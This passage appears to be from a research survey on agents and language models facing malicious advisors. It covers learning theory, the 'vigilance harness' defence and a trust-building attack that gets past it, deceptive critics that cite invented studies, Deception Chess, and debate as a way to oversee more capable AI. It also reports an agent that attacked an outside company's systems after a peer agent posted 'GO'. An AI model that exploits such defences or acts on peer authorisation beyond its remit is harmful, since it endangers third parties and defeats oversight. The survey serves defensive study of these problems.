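Suppose the advice puts the threshold at 70% instead. The agent can play safe slightly more often than that for a while, then slightly less often, and see whether the opponent's behaviour changes. If it does, the true threshold is close to 70% and the advice is good enough to use. If not, the agent can fall back on a no-regret method. Handina and colleagues proved that in games with two actions per player, this guarantees both near-Stackelberg results from accurate advice and no regret from inaccurate advice, if the opponent adapts quickly enough.

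They also proved that no algorithm can provide both guarantees in every repeated game against every no-regret opponent. In the proof, an opponent meets the no-regret condition over the whole game but steers the agent away from the actions that make the Stackelberg strategy work. Even when the opponent adapts at a known speed, confirming the advice can take as long as finding the strategy without it.

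An agent that knows how quickly the opponent adapts can still get a weaker guarantee. By trying the advice and checking the results, it can do at least as well as in some outcome that two no-regret players could have reached by themselves. It does better with some opponents and some advice.

### Learners that can and cannot ignore bad advice

A reinforcement learner improves by trying actions and observing the rewards. Whether this lets it overcome bad advice depends on how it combines the advice with what it has learned. *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a task that has one state and two actions. The right action gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives 0, but the advisor assigns a probability of 0.01 to the right action and 0.99 to the wrong one. The agent multiplies its own probability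 for each action by the advisor's, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the agent uses SARSA or Q-learning, two standard methods that learn the value of each action. These methods need explicit exploration, so the agent continues to give the action it considers worse a small probability $\varepsilon$. Even after it has learned the values perfectly, its chance of taking the right action is

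$$\frac{0.01\,(1-\varepsilon)}{0.01\,(1-\varepsilon) + 0.99\,\varepsilon}$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ this is about 16%, so the agent takes the wrong action about five times out of six even though its learned values favour the right one. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it takes the right action half the time, and even at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ it takes the wrong one in about 9% of cases.

Policy gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly, based on the rewards that followed. They do not need forced exploration, so the agent's own probability for the wrong action can shrink towards zero. Once that probability has fallen to one in ten thousand, the agent takes the wrong action only about 1% of the time despite the advice. A SARSA agent could presumably overcome the bad advice too if its designer gradually reduced $\varepsilon$ to zero, because its learned values were correct all along.

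An advisor is harder to guard against when the agent must obey it. In another example from the same paper, the agent can take a reward of 1 now or move to a second state, where one action earns 10 and the other loses 10. The advisor always forces it to take the losing action there. Q-learning values the second state as if the agent were free to choose the best action, so the agent keeps going there and losing 10. SARSA and policy gradient learn from the rewards the agent actually receives, so the agent learns to take the 1 and avoid the state where it would be forced to lose.

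Policy gradient agents also need a learning rule that accounts for the advice. Plisnier and colleagues report that PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, failed to learn when even a few orders overrode its actions. They avoid this by applying the learning rule to the combined policy. In *The Actor-Advisor* (2019), they found that the less certain the advice is, the more easily the agent learns to ignore it. When the advisor leaves the agent no choice, the learning signal for that state is zero, so if the orders later stop, the agent has learned nothing about what to do there.

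Saving advice for reuse can make bad advice last longer. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) tested an agent that stores recommendations and applies them again in similar states. Looser similarity criteria helped early in training, but with them the agent later kept using advice that no longer fit and never settled on a good policy. The method also remained sensitive to advice that was only 90% accurate.

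Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning*, use one algorithm to evaluate an advisor and another to learn with its help. They report that their methods are robust to poor advice, but the advisors they consider, such as standard models of how wildfires spread, are imperfect rather than malicious.

### Late results and permanent harm

All these methods depend on results, which may come late. If the share-price agent learned each day's outcome 20 days late, the nine constant liars would mislead it for 24 days instead of four.

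Many decisions reveal only the result of the action taken. A pilot who turns left on a controller's advice may never find out whether there was a hill straight ahead. By contrast, a share price lets an agent check every expert's prediction at once. In Komiyama's setting, when the agent sees only the result for the forecast it selected, the regret guarantee weakens from $\sqrt{T}$ growth to roughly $T^{2/3}$.

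Even when results are immediate, bad advice can do a lot of harm while an agent learns. Suppose the policy gradient agent in the one-state task starts with no preference between the two actions. After combining its policy with the advice, it takes the right action only 1% of the time. Under the basic learning rule, a reward of zero changes nothing, so the agent needs 100 attempts on average to receive its first reward and begin to learn.

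That may be acceptable when a wrong action only wastes a little time, but not when it could kill someone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume that the agent can recover from every mistake. If it can't, disaster may be likely even when the average loss is low. For example, an agent that runs a 0.1% risk of disaster in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without one.

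Plaut and colleagues therefore aim for the total extra risk of catastrophe, not just the average per round, to shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The agent cannot achieve this by trial and error, because an untried action might be disastrous. Instead, it asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations and reuses the answers in similar ones.

They proved that, in general, an agent must either ask its mentor constantly or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. If the mentor's behaviour follows a sufficiently learnable pattern, however, the agent can ask less and less often and still avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor does. The mentor need not be perfect, but because the guarantee is relative to the mentor's own record, an agent with a malicious mentor could meet it and still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

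## Language-model agents facing a malicious advisor

An agent using the 2022 method calculates how likely a recommendation would be in each state. A language-model agent normally skips this calculation and produces a decision after reading the advisor's message along with everything else about the task. The message can also contain reasons, so a malicious advisor can argue for its advice.

### Harmful advice in three tasks

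Robinson and colleagues built their tasks mostly from real material. In four web tasks, the agent followed links between pages copied from real sites, looking for a safe demo of a video game. It failed if it reached a page with a virus or ran out of moves. In ten shopping tasks, it chose among four listings, and in ten coding tasks, it chose among four proposed changes to a program.

GPT-5 played the advisor. Before each decision, it sent the agent a sentence or two of argument, which the agent's instructions described as another player's opinion. Helpful and malicious advisors could use the same fact in opposite ways. For example, when a listing offered a 1969 Camaro for about half the price of similar cars, the helpful advisor warned that the price was suspiciously low, while the malicious one presented the car as a bargain.

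| Model | No advice | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 67% | 30% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69% | 23% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73% | 25% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74% | 47% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% | 30% | 75% |

On average, malicious advice lowered the success rate by 40.6 percentage points and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. In the shopping tasks, malicious advice cut the success rate from 68% to 22%, slightly worse than picking a listing at random. Models that did well unaided were not reliably better at resisting malicious advice.

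Unaided agents already succeeded 71% of the time, so helpful advice had fewer failures to prevent than malicious advice had successes to undo. Helpful advice prevented 69% of the failures, while malicious advice undid 57% of the successes. By that measure, these models were at least as easy to help as to mislead. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found the opposite among models that saw their peers' answers. Compared with a divided group, a unanimously wrong group led models to give up far more correct answers. A unanimously right group had a much smaller effect on how many wrong answers they fixed.

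The sample of 24 tasks is small, and each web task changes a model's web success rate by 25 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 75% to zero on the web tasks but only from 70% to 60% on the coding tasks, and differences like this may be partly luck. The overall decline is much better supported, since success fell in all 18 combinations of model and task type. The agents may have been easier to mislead than they would be in practice, because they could not run the code they were judging and had to answer with a single letter or number.

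### Models that could judge the advice but followed it anyway

Robinson and colleagues also asked the same models to rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to +1 (serves the goal as well as possible). On average, the models rated harmful advice −0.47 and helpful advice +0.54. They often acted on harmful advice when they weren't asked to rate it, even though their ratings show that they could tell it from helpful advice.

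Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models trust others naively. They suggest that this comes from training on human feedback, which rewards a model for satisfying users and may teach it to go along with what it is told. This is a hypothesis, since they did not compare models with different training.

Some of the models' judgements were also weaker than the averages suggest. The models rated the right change +0.92 in the coding tasks, but rated the right link only +0.05 in the web tasks, barely better than neutral. Harmful actions averaged −0.47, but a model could still have rated individual ones highly. Some of the failures may therefore have been ordinary mistakes about the task.

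### Keeping the advisor's arguments away from the decision

If a model judges advice better when someone asks it to, a designer can make it do so every time. Robinson and colleagues' defence, which they call a vigilance harness, puts three separate queries to a language model at each decision:

1. The first query reads the advisor's message and reduces it to a single action, such as following a particular link.
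2. The second query asks for the value $v$ of that action, from −1 to 1, without showing the advisor's message.
3. The third query asks what the agent should do, without showing either the advice or its value.

The harness then updates a score $w$ for the advisor, which runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. It treats $w$ as the probability that the advisor is helpful and applies Bayes' rule, on the assumption that a helpful advisor proposes an action of value $v$ with a likelihood of $(1+v)/2$ and a malicious one with a likelihood of $(1-v)/2$. This gives

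$$p = \frac{w\,(1+v)}{w\,(1+v) + (1-w)(1-v)}$$

The score moves only part of the way to $p$, and moves less when the value is close to zero:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + 0.5\,|v|\,(p - w)$$

Suppose the advisor's first recommendation gets a value of −0.5. Then $p$ is 0.25, and the new score is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0.25 - 0.5) = 0.4375$$

The harness gives the advised action $w$ points and the agent's own choice $c$ points, where $c$ stands for the agent's capability. If the two differ, the agent follows the advice only when $w > c$. Robinson and colleagues set $c$ to an estimate of the model's unaided success rate in each kind of task, which averaged about 0.7. At $c = 0.7$, an agent with a score of 0.4375 would ignore the advice.

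The results depend heavily on $c$. A single message can move $w$ from its starting value of 0.5 to no lower than 0.25 and no higher than 0.75. With $c = 0.2$ the agent therefore follows the first message however bad it looks, and malicious advice cut success to 1%. With $c = 0.8$ one message is never enough to make it follow the advice, so in the shopping and coding tasks, where each task is one decision, success with helpful advice was about the same as with no advisor.

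Robinson and colleagues compared the harness with a warning in the agent's instructions that the recommendation might be helpful or manipulative. When the advice was malicious, the harness raised the success rate by 36.4 points and the warning raised it by 18.1. When the advice was helpful, the harness lowered the success rate by 17.2 points and the warning lowered it by 15.6. The table gives the resulting success rates.

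| Agent | Malicious advice, all tasks | Helpful advice, all tasks | Malicious advice, shopping and coding | Helpful advice, shopping and coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 71% | 71% | 67% | 67% |
| No defence | 31% | 91% | 31% | 95% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% | 46% | 82% |
| Harness, c = unaided success rate | 67% | 74% | 65% | 78% |
| Harness, c = 0.5 | 53% | 76% | 57% | 97% |

With Robinson and colleagues' main setting, the harness kept less than 3 of the 20 points that helpful advice had added, so an agent that ignored every advisor would do about as well. They nevertheless write that the harness largely keeps the benefits of helpful advice.

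On these figures, the harness does best only when between about 32% and 39% of advisors are malicious. Below that range, an agent with no defence does best, and above it, an agent that ignores all advisors does. Twenty-four tasks are too few to establish such a narrow advantage.

The last row of the table looks more promising. With $c = 0.5$, the agent follows an advisor's first message exactly when the model gives the advised action a positive value. In the shopping and coding tasks, this agent beat the undefended one under both kinds of advice and kept the whole benefit of a helpful advisor. But in the web tasks it succeeded only 33% of the time with helpful advice, compared with 79% unaided. Robinson and colleagues note this exception but do not explain it. Perhaps the agent wastes moves by switching between its own route and the advisor's. Choosing the best setting after seeing the results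 also tends to overstate its performance, so $c = 0.5$ would need a test on new tasks.

### When the agent's own valuation is wrong

The harness relies entirely on the model's valuations because it doesn't use the outcomes of earlier advice. Robinson and colleagues saw the effect of this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto goals. The models rated harmful plans less negatively there than in the three main tasks, and Sokoban was the only game or task in which the warning protected agents better than the harness did.

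A malicious advisor could exploit such errors. The valuing query does not include the advisor's arguments, but the advisor still chooses which action the query will assess and can look for harmful actions that seem good. Two harmful actions valued at +0.8 would raise $w$ from 0.5 to 0.66 and then to 0.77, enough to overrule an agent with $c = 0.7$. The harness also reduces trust in honest advisors when the model makes mistakes. Like endogenous discounting, it lowers trust in an advisor for contradicting what the agent already believes.

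A malicious advisor can also build trust with good advice before it lies. If it makes five good recommendations, each with a value of +0.9, its score rises to 0.97. If it then recommends an action that the agent's own model values at −0.8, the score drops only to 0.89, and the agent still follows the advice. A second such lie lowers the score to 0.72, so an agent with $c = 0.7$ would follow that one too. The designer could prevent this by blocking any action with a clearly negative value, whatever the advisor's score. The published experiments do not test this attack, because each advisor was either helpful or malicious throughout.

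### False criticism backed by real sources

Advisors can also do harm by objecting to an agent's existing decision. In *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025) studied a common arrangement in which one model answers a question, a second criticises the answer, and the first may then revise it. They told the first model to assess the criticism and change its answer only for good reason. A malicious critic objected only to correct answers.

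The weakest critic picked a stock phrase expressing doubt. A stronger critic made up its own argument, either citing invented studies in a scholarly tone or raising doubts in a conversational tone. The table shows accuracy after one round with this stronger critic on WinoGrande, a set of questions about what a word in a sentence refers to.

| Model | No criticism | Invented studies | Conversational doubts |
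|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.8% | 46.5% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.4% | 34.8% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 87.1% | 31.8% | 40.4% |
| o3-mini | 88.5% | 79.7% | 62.9% |
| o4-mini | 91.3% | 84.6% | 71.7% |

The malicious critic left wrong answers alone, so the fall in accuracy shows how often a model gave up a correct answer. When the critic cited invented studies, GPT-4o abandoned 63% of its correct answers and o4-mini abandoned 7%. Both are now old models. OpenAI had trained o3-mini and o4-mini to reason step by step before answering, which probably helped them notice weak arguments.

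Ming and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two styles of criticism. In their figures, however, the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini lost more accuracy on all four question sets when a malicious critic raised conversational doubts than when it cited invented studies. Perhaps a careful reader can reject an invented study more easily than a vague doubt because the study makes a definite claim.

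The strongest critic quoted passages from the web. To build a test for it, Ming and colleagues had a model search for evidence supporting a wrong answer, and kept a question only if three separate searches all found such evidence. One question asked which product can be made using petroleum as a raw material, and the expected answer was plastic soda bottles. The critic argued for the wrong answer, aluminium cans, citing a real page that correctly described a refinery whose petroleum coke goes to aluminium smelters.

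Most of the stronger models lost more than half their accuracy with this critic, with o4-mini again the exception. Some of the changed answers may have been defensible, since the test used questions for which evidence supported another answer. When Ming and colleagues allowed the models to say that more than one answer might be right, none did so in more than 16% of cases with the malicious critic. Ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy fell similarly on questions that an accompanying passage settled.

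Over four rounds with a critic that always objected, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 often switched back and forth between right and wrong answers, while o4-mini mostly kept the same answer. A more capable critic could lower accuracy more. Qwen2.5's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 95.3% to 66.3% when a copy of itself cited made-up studies, and to 57.2% when GPT-4.1 did.

### Noticing a speaker's motives

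A listener might discount such criticism if it considered why the critic was speaking. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do this, starting with a game about counting coloured dots. The player with the harder picture either received the other player's advice or secretly observed the other player's real answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their answers less towards the advice than towards the observed answer. They also moved them less when the players were competing than when they shared the reward.

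In a second experiment, the models judged products that someone had recommended. The speaker was a stranger, neighbour, friend or lover of the listener and received one of four payments, from nothing to $1,000. Wu and colleagues compared the models' judgements with a formula for an ideal listener, who assumes that the speaker tries to maximise

$$h\,R_{\text{listener}} + (1-h)\,R_{\text{speaker}}$$

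Here the two $R$ terms are what the listener and the speaker gain, and $h$, from 0 to 1, is how much the speaker cares about the listener. The ideal listener works backwards from the recommendation to the product's likely quality, so a large payment to a stranger makes the recommendation less convincing. GPT-4o's judgements had a correlation of 0.91 with this formula, compared with about 0.7 for the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

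The formula does not cover malice, because at $h = 0$ the speaker is completely selfish but does not want the listener to do badly. A model could therefore match the formula perfectly and still be unable to handle a malicious advisor. The 2025 method for learning an advisor's type does not cover malice either.

Sensitivity to motives nearly disappeared in realistic material. Wu and colleagues gave three models the transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with brand names removed. They asked separately about the product's quality, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel benefited from the deal. The correlation between the models' answers and those of the ideal listener was at most 0.19. A reminder to think about the channel's intentions and incentives raised it to between 0.03 and 0.31, depending on the model and the wording of the question. The models also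 matched the ideal listener better on short transcripts than on long ones, so irrelevant detail may have kept them from taking motives into account.

These correlations measure whether a model's opinion of a product fits its own opinion of the speaker. A low correlation means the two opinions do not fit consistently, but the model's opinion of the product could still be correct.

Reasoning models did worse than GPT-4o in the recommendation experiment but better against Ming and colleagues' critics. These results are compatible because a model that rarely changes its answer will resist a deceptive advisor without detecting the advisor's intent, and will also be hard to correct.

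### Telling correction from manipulation

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, separate good judgement from stubbornness. They chose questions that a model answered the same way every time, some correctly and some wrongly. A simulated user then pushed for a different answer, which was wrong in the first case and right in the second. If $H$ is the share of cases in which the model gives in to a user who is right, and $F$ the share in which it gives in to one who is wrong, its ability to tell them apart is

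$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A model that gives in to 84% of users who are right and 50% of users who are wrong scores about 1, as does a model that gives in to 50% and 16%. The second model is misled less often only because it gives in less often to all users.

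Of seven models, only GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro distinguished well between right and wrong users, with discrimination scores between 1.5 and 1.8. They gave in to a wrong user at most 25% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong. The other four models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and three sizes of Ministral 3, had discrimination scores below 0.9.

More forceful wording usually added little pressure, and it made the two GPT-6 models less likely to give in. Citing a textbook that the model could not look up worked better, making five of the seven models more likely to give in than simple disagreement did. It also made four of them worse at telling right users from wrong ones. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real ones should have become better at telling them apart.

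Basta and colleagues also told models to change an answer only if an argument or fact survived re-examination. When the user claimed expertise, this instruction cut Llama's concessions to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also cut concessions to right users from 99% to 38%. It reduced both kinds of concession in GPT-6 Luna too, without making the model better at telling right users from wrong ones. Robinson and colleagues' warning similarly hurt agents given good advice nearly as much as it helped those given malicious advice.

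### Checking the advice

Models may resist deception better by asking for proof than by being generally suspicious. In Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim's *AREG*, a game in which one model tries to persuade another to give up its money, models that asked for verification defended themselves better than models that refused outright. Skill at persuading was only weakly related to skill at resisting (correlation 0.33), so a model that argues well is not necessarily hard to fool.

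An agent also has to know when checking is worth the effort. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven models 324 situations in which a partner might fail but was not trying to deceive. The instructions included how the partner behaved and what each action cost, so the best choice could be calculated exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of the situations, and the other models did so in 57% to 82%.

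Models repeatedly bought tests that cost more than they were worth. In one case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of 32 situations where the best choice was to skip it.

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a language model can perform almost ideally with an unreliable partner, at least when it knows the rules by which the partner fails. Such robustness does not imply resilience to deliberate deception. GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same family, fell from 69% to 23% in Robinson and colleagues' tasks, where nobody had told it how the advisor behaved.

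Giving agents tools to check advice does not solve the problem by itself. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a plausible but wrong suggestion, such as a mistaken guess about where a bug was, to each task in six existing sets. For most of the tasks, a model with access to the correct solution wrote the suggestion, much as a malicious advisor might. The suggestion was never an order, and in many tasks the agents could read files, run commands and test their work.

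Scores still fell in 29 of 30 combinations of model and task set. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell the most, from 67.4% to 36.0% on command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 was generally the most resistant, losing between 6% and 16% of its original score. In Robinson and colleagues' tasks, malicious advice reduced the same model's successes by more than half. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but being able to test a suggestion probably helped, as did hearing it once instead of before every move.

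In one of the six sets, the agent dealt with a simulated customer who would drop a bad idea if the agent objected. The five models still lost 11% to 37% of their scores. They did worse with a customer who wanted a detailed explanation before accepting a better solution. Warning the agents about misleading suggestions helped only partly.

A designer can sometimes prevent an advisor from arguing an agent into an action by requiring authorisation through a channel the advisor cannot write to. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent reasoned that it should not attack an outside company's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on a shared message board. It took the post as authorisation. Basta and colleagues used a separate channel for authorisation in a second experiment, where models acted as customer-support agents that could change an account's email address only if a system message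 confirmed the customer's identity. The customer could claim authority, cite sources or repeat the demand, but could not write the system message.

In 960 conversations each, five of the seven models never changed the address without confirmation of the customer's identity, and they carried out at least 98% of the confirmed requests. One of the five was Llama, which had given up nearly every correct answer under pressure. Ministral 3B broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, and in 45 of those the customer had claimed some kind of authority. Ministral 8B rarely broke it, but it refused half of the customers whose identity the system had confirmed and falsely told another fifth that it had changed the address.

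## When the advisor knows far more than the agent

An agent can protect itself from a lying advisor if it has good senses, sees the results of earlier advice, or can confirm the advice through a channel the advisor does not control. A beginner who gets chess advice from a much stronger player may have none of these protections. The beginner can't tell whether a strange-looking move is brilliant or disastrous, and may not find out until the game is lost.

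### A chess advisor with unknown motives

In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2021), Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues proposed recreating this situation with machines. The "oracle" of the title is a future AI system far more capable than people, whose makers let it only exchange messages. They chose chess because programs already play it far better than any human.

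At the start of a game, the player gets one of two advisors at random. The friendly one wants the player to win and the hostile one wants the player to lose. Both advisors are much stronger than the player and the opponent. The player knows how likely each advisor is but not which one it has. Before every move, the advisor sends a message, which could be one suggested move, several moves, or moves with reasons.

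At first, all four parties would be programs that learn by playing, as AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules alone. The opponent would train separately so that it does not learn to account for the advisors. People could later take the player's role.

The main quantity to measure would be the threshold probability of friendliness below which the trained player does best to ignore its advisor. Miller and colleagues write that a threshold of 40% would be worse news than one of 20%. Dworczak and Smolin could derive such thresholds for problems with a few states, but chess is too complicated for that, so the experimenters would have to find the threshold through training. To see whether the player is using the advice, they could make it choose a move first and then allow it only to keep that move or switch to an advised one.

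A player with no judgement of its own can only obey or ignore. If obeying a friendly advisor raises its chance of winning by $g$ and obeying a hostile one lowers it by $h$, it should obey when the probability $p$ of a friendly advisor satisfies

$$p > \frac{h}{g+h}$$

Suppose a player has a 50% chance of winning, which a friendly advisor would raise to 95% and a hostile one would cut to 5%. Following the advice improves the player's chance only if the advisor is more than 50% likely to be friendly. If the player is losing badly and has a 2% chance, a friendly advisor could raise it to 30%, while a hostile one could lower it by only 2 points. The threshold then drops to about 7%.

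A desperate player therefore follows almost anyone, so we learn little from it about handling doubtful advice. Miller and colleagues suggest identifying these cases by tracking the player's estimate of its chances of winning. Another option is a version of Go in which the player tries to maximise its final score, because a bad score can always get worse.

### Moves that only look good

A player with some skill can reject moves it recognizes as bad. A hostile advisor that recommended an obvious blunder would reveal its intent, so it has to steer the game towards positions where a losing move looks strong and fails only several moves later. Whether a move looks strong depends on how people judge moves, so the advisor needs to understand human mistakes as well as chess.

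This is risky for the advisor. The opponent may fail to punish the bad move, which gives the player time to notice what was wrong with it. Good advice given to gain trust may also put the player in a strong enough position to win without further help.

A hostile advisor can copy anything a friendly one says, and the best move can look absurd to a human, as computer analysis of chess endings has shown. A friendly advisor may therefore have to recommend moves that look strong to the player, even when a strange-looking move would be better.

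An advisor can prove its good intentions only by doing something that a hostile advisor would not or could not do. Miller and colleagues use a game to show when this is possible. The player opens two of many doors, one after the other. One door has a large prize behind it, another has a small prize, and the rest have nothing. The advisor knows where everything is and names a door before each choice.

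If the advisor is likely enough to be friendly, the player should open the first door it names. A friendly advisor names the door with the large prize, but a hostile one never does, because it could then keep the player only from the small prize. A player who finds the large prize can therefore trust the second recommendation.

The game could also include a trap that goes off only if the player opens its door second, and that does much more harm than the large prize does good. A hostile advisor would then let the player have the large prize first to get them into the trap. The friendly advisor can no longer prove that it is friendly by its first recommendation, for the same reason that honesty on a small decision proves little when a bigger one is coming.

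### Two games of Deception Chess

In *Deception Chess*, Zane (2023) tried a related arrangement with people. A weak player faced a computer program with the help of three stronger players, who argued with each other in a text chat. One was honest, and the other two secretly tried to make the player lose.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, about 800–900 | Max, new to chess |
| Advisors | About 1500–1600 | About 1900 |
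| Opponent | Komodo 12, about 1200–1300 | Komodo 10, officially 1400 but probably weaker |
| Rating scale | US Chess Federation (rough estimates) | Chess.com |
| Result | Alex won | Max lost |

On scales like these, a player rated 400 points above another should score about 91%. Zane wanted an opponent that would reliably beat the player and lose to the advisors. In the first game, Alex and the advisors were too close in strength for that.

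In game 1 the two liars, Aphyer and Adam, mostly recommended good moves for the first half of the game to build trust. Adam then suggested a pawn advance that was Alex's first big mistake, but the program also made several mistakes and Alex won. Despite winning, Alex ended the game 70% sure that Aphyer was the honest advisor.

The honest advisor, Zane, once recommended a queen move that would have given the opponent good chances, and Aphyer talked Alex out of it, probably by accident. Later Zane found a strong move that appeared to give up material, and the others were too suspicious to let Alex play it. He wondered afterwards whether he should have kept such moves to himself.

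Lying was also difficult. Adam proposed a king move that everybody disliked, then felt he had to keep defending it, since an honest advisor would not change his mind just because two liars disagreed with him.

In game 2, Conor was the honest advisor, and Blake and Henri were lying. Max was unfamiliar with chess notation and at least once played a move that nobody had suggested. The decisive moment came on move 22, when Blake urged Max to take a rook. Conor insisted this was a terrible blunder, but time was short and Max took the rook at once. The program took Max's queen in reply and gave checkmate on move 34.

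Max said afterwards that he had been sure Blake was lying, yet under time pressure he still took Blake's advice. He had not realised that there were two liars, but once he knew, he identified Henri with 90% confidence. Max therefore lost even though he was better than Alex at detecting the liars.

The honest advisor seems to have struggled more when the skill gap was wider. Max could not follow more than a move or two of analysis, so the advisors argued about general principles instead, where the liars could sound as convincing as Conor.

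Two games are too few to support much of this, and no more followed. One win in two is compatible with any true winning rate from about 1% to 99%. The games also differed in the player, the opponent and the size of the skill gap. There were no comparison games with three honest advisors or with none, so Max might have lost with honest advisors too.

The survey *AI Deception* (2023) describes a related 2023 experiment by Banovic and co-authors. Participants deferred to a confident but untrustworthy chess program even when a trustworthy one was also advising them.

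### One advisor or two opposed ones

Researchers studying how people could supervise more capable AI systems have compared two arrangements on a much larger scale. In "consultancy", one expert argues for an answer, and a less informed judge, in the agent's position, asks questions and decides. In "debate", two experts argue for opposite answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge.

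Experimenters usually make the consultant argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The judge therefore faces something like Miller and colleagues' random advisor, with a 50% chance that it is hostile.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used two-answer questions about science-fiction stories that the experts could read and the judge could not. The experts were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, now an old model. They wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one that seemed most persuasive. They argued for three rounds, and software marked their quotations as verified if the words appeared in the story.

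| Judge | No expert | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model that could read the story itself scored about 93%. When a single consultant misled a judge, it was most often because the judge had failed to get the consultant to reveal the key passage. In debate, the other expert had a strong incentive to quote that passage.

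Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, because the extra persuasiveness helped those arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. This is a bad sign for an agent with a single, much more capable advisor. In debate, the extra persuasiveness helped the expert with the right answer more, so accuracy rose. But that result also depended on the verified quotations, since an expert who could invent passages could have made up a story to fit the wrong answer.

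*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, including sets on mathematics, logic and images. The experts were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were language models of equal or lower ability. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every set.

The benefit of debate was less clear when Kenton and colleagues compared it with having no expert. Debate helped when the experts could read an article that the judge could not, though judges did better still when they read the article themselves. When judge and experts had the same information and differed only in ability, debate helped a little or not at all, and the weakest judge did better alone. Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat when the consultant is wrong half the time.

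Other consultants argued for the answer they believed, which was right in 71% to 88% of cases, depending on the type of question. Judges were just as convinced when these consultants were wrong as when they were right. In debates, judges were much better at noticing that the stronger model had picked the wrong answer, but slightly more likely to reject a right one.

### What a wrong expert does to people

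In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from GPT-4o. With one consultant, average accuracy barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%. That average conceals how much damage the wrong consultants did, which shows up when the 448 sessions are split by what the consultant argued for.

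| The consultant argued for | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| A falsehood | 230 | 61% | 37% |

About half of the people who had been right changed their minds when the consultant told them they were wrong. Good advice added 22 points and bad advice took away 23.5. By the formula for a player who can only obey or ignore advice, these people should have listened only if the consultant was at least 52% likely to be arguing for the truth. The same calculation gives 67% for the language-model agents of Robinson and colleagues, though the tasks are very different.

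In another 448 sessions, debate between two opposed advisors raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Accuracy was much higher than with a single deceptive advisor but well below that with a single truthful one. On these figures, a single advisor would lead to higher accuracy than a debate only if it was more than about 70% likely to argue for the truth. People who had known that probability might have responded to the advice differently.

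Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a similar comparison with a newer expert, Claude Opus 4.5. Their 507 participants judged statements about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, and about half began with a false idea of the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Participants chose between only two statements, so guessing would have been right about half the time, and after a debate they were still wrong more than two times in five.

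Groups of judges did better than single judges. With weighted voting, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions, but the increase they found on those questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance.

When language models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop might be due to chance.

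The way experts argue can also affect judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which slanted rhetoric moved verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong.

### When a critic helps

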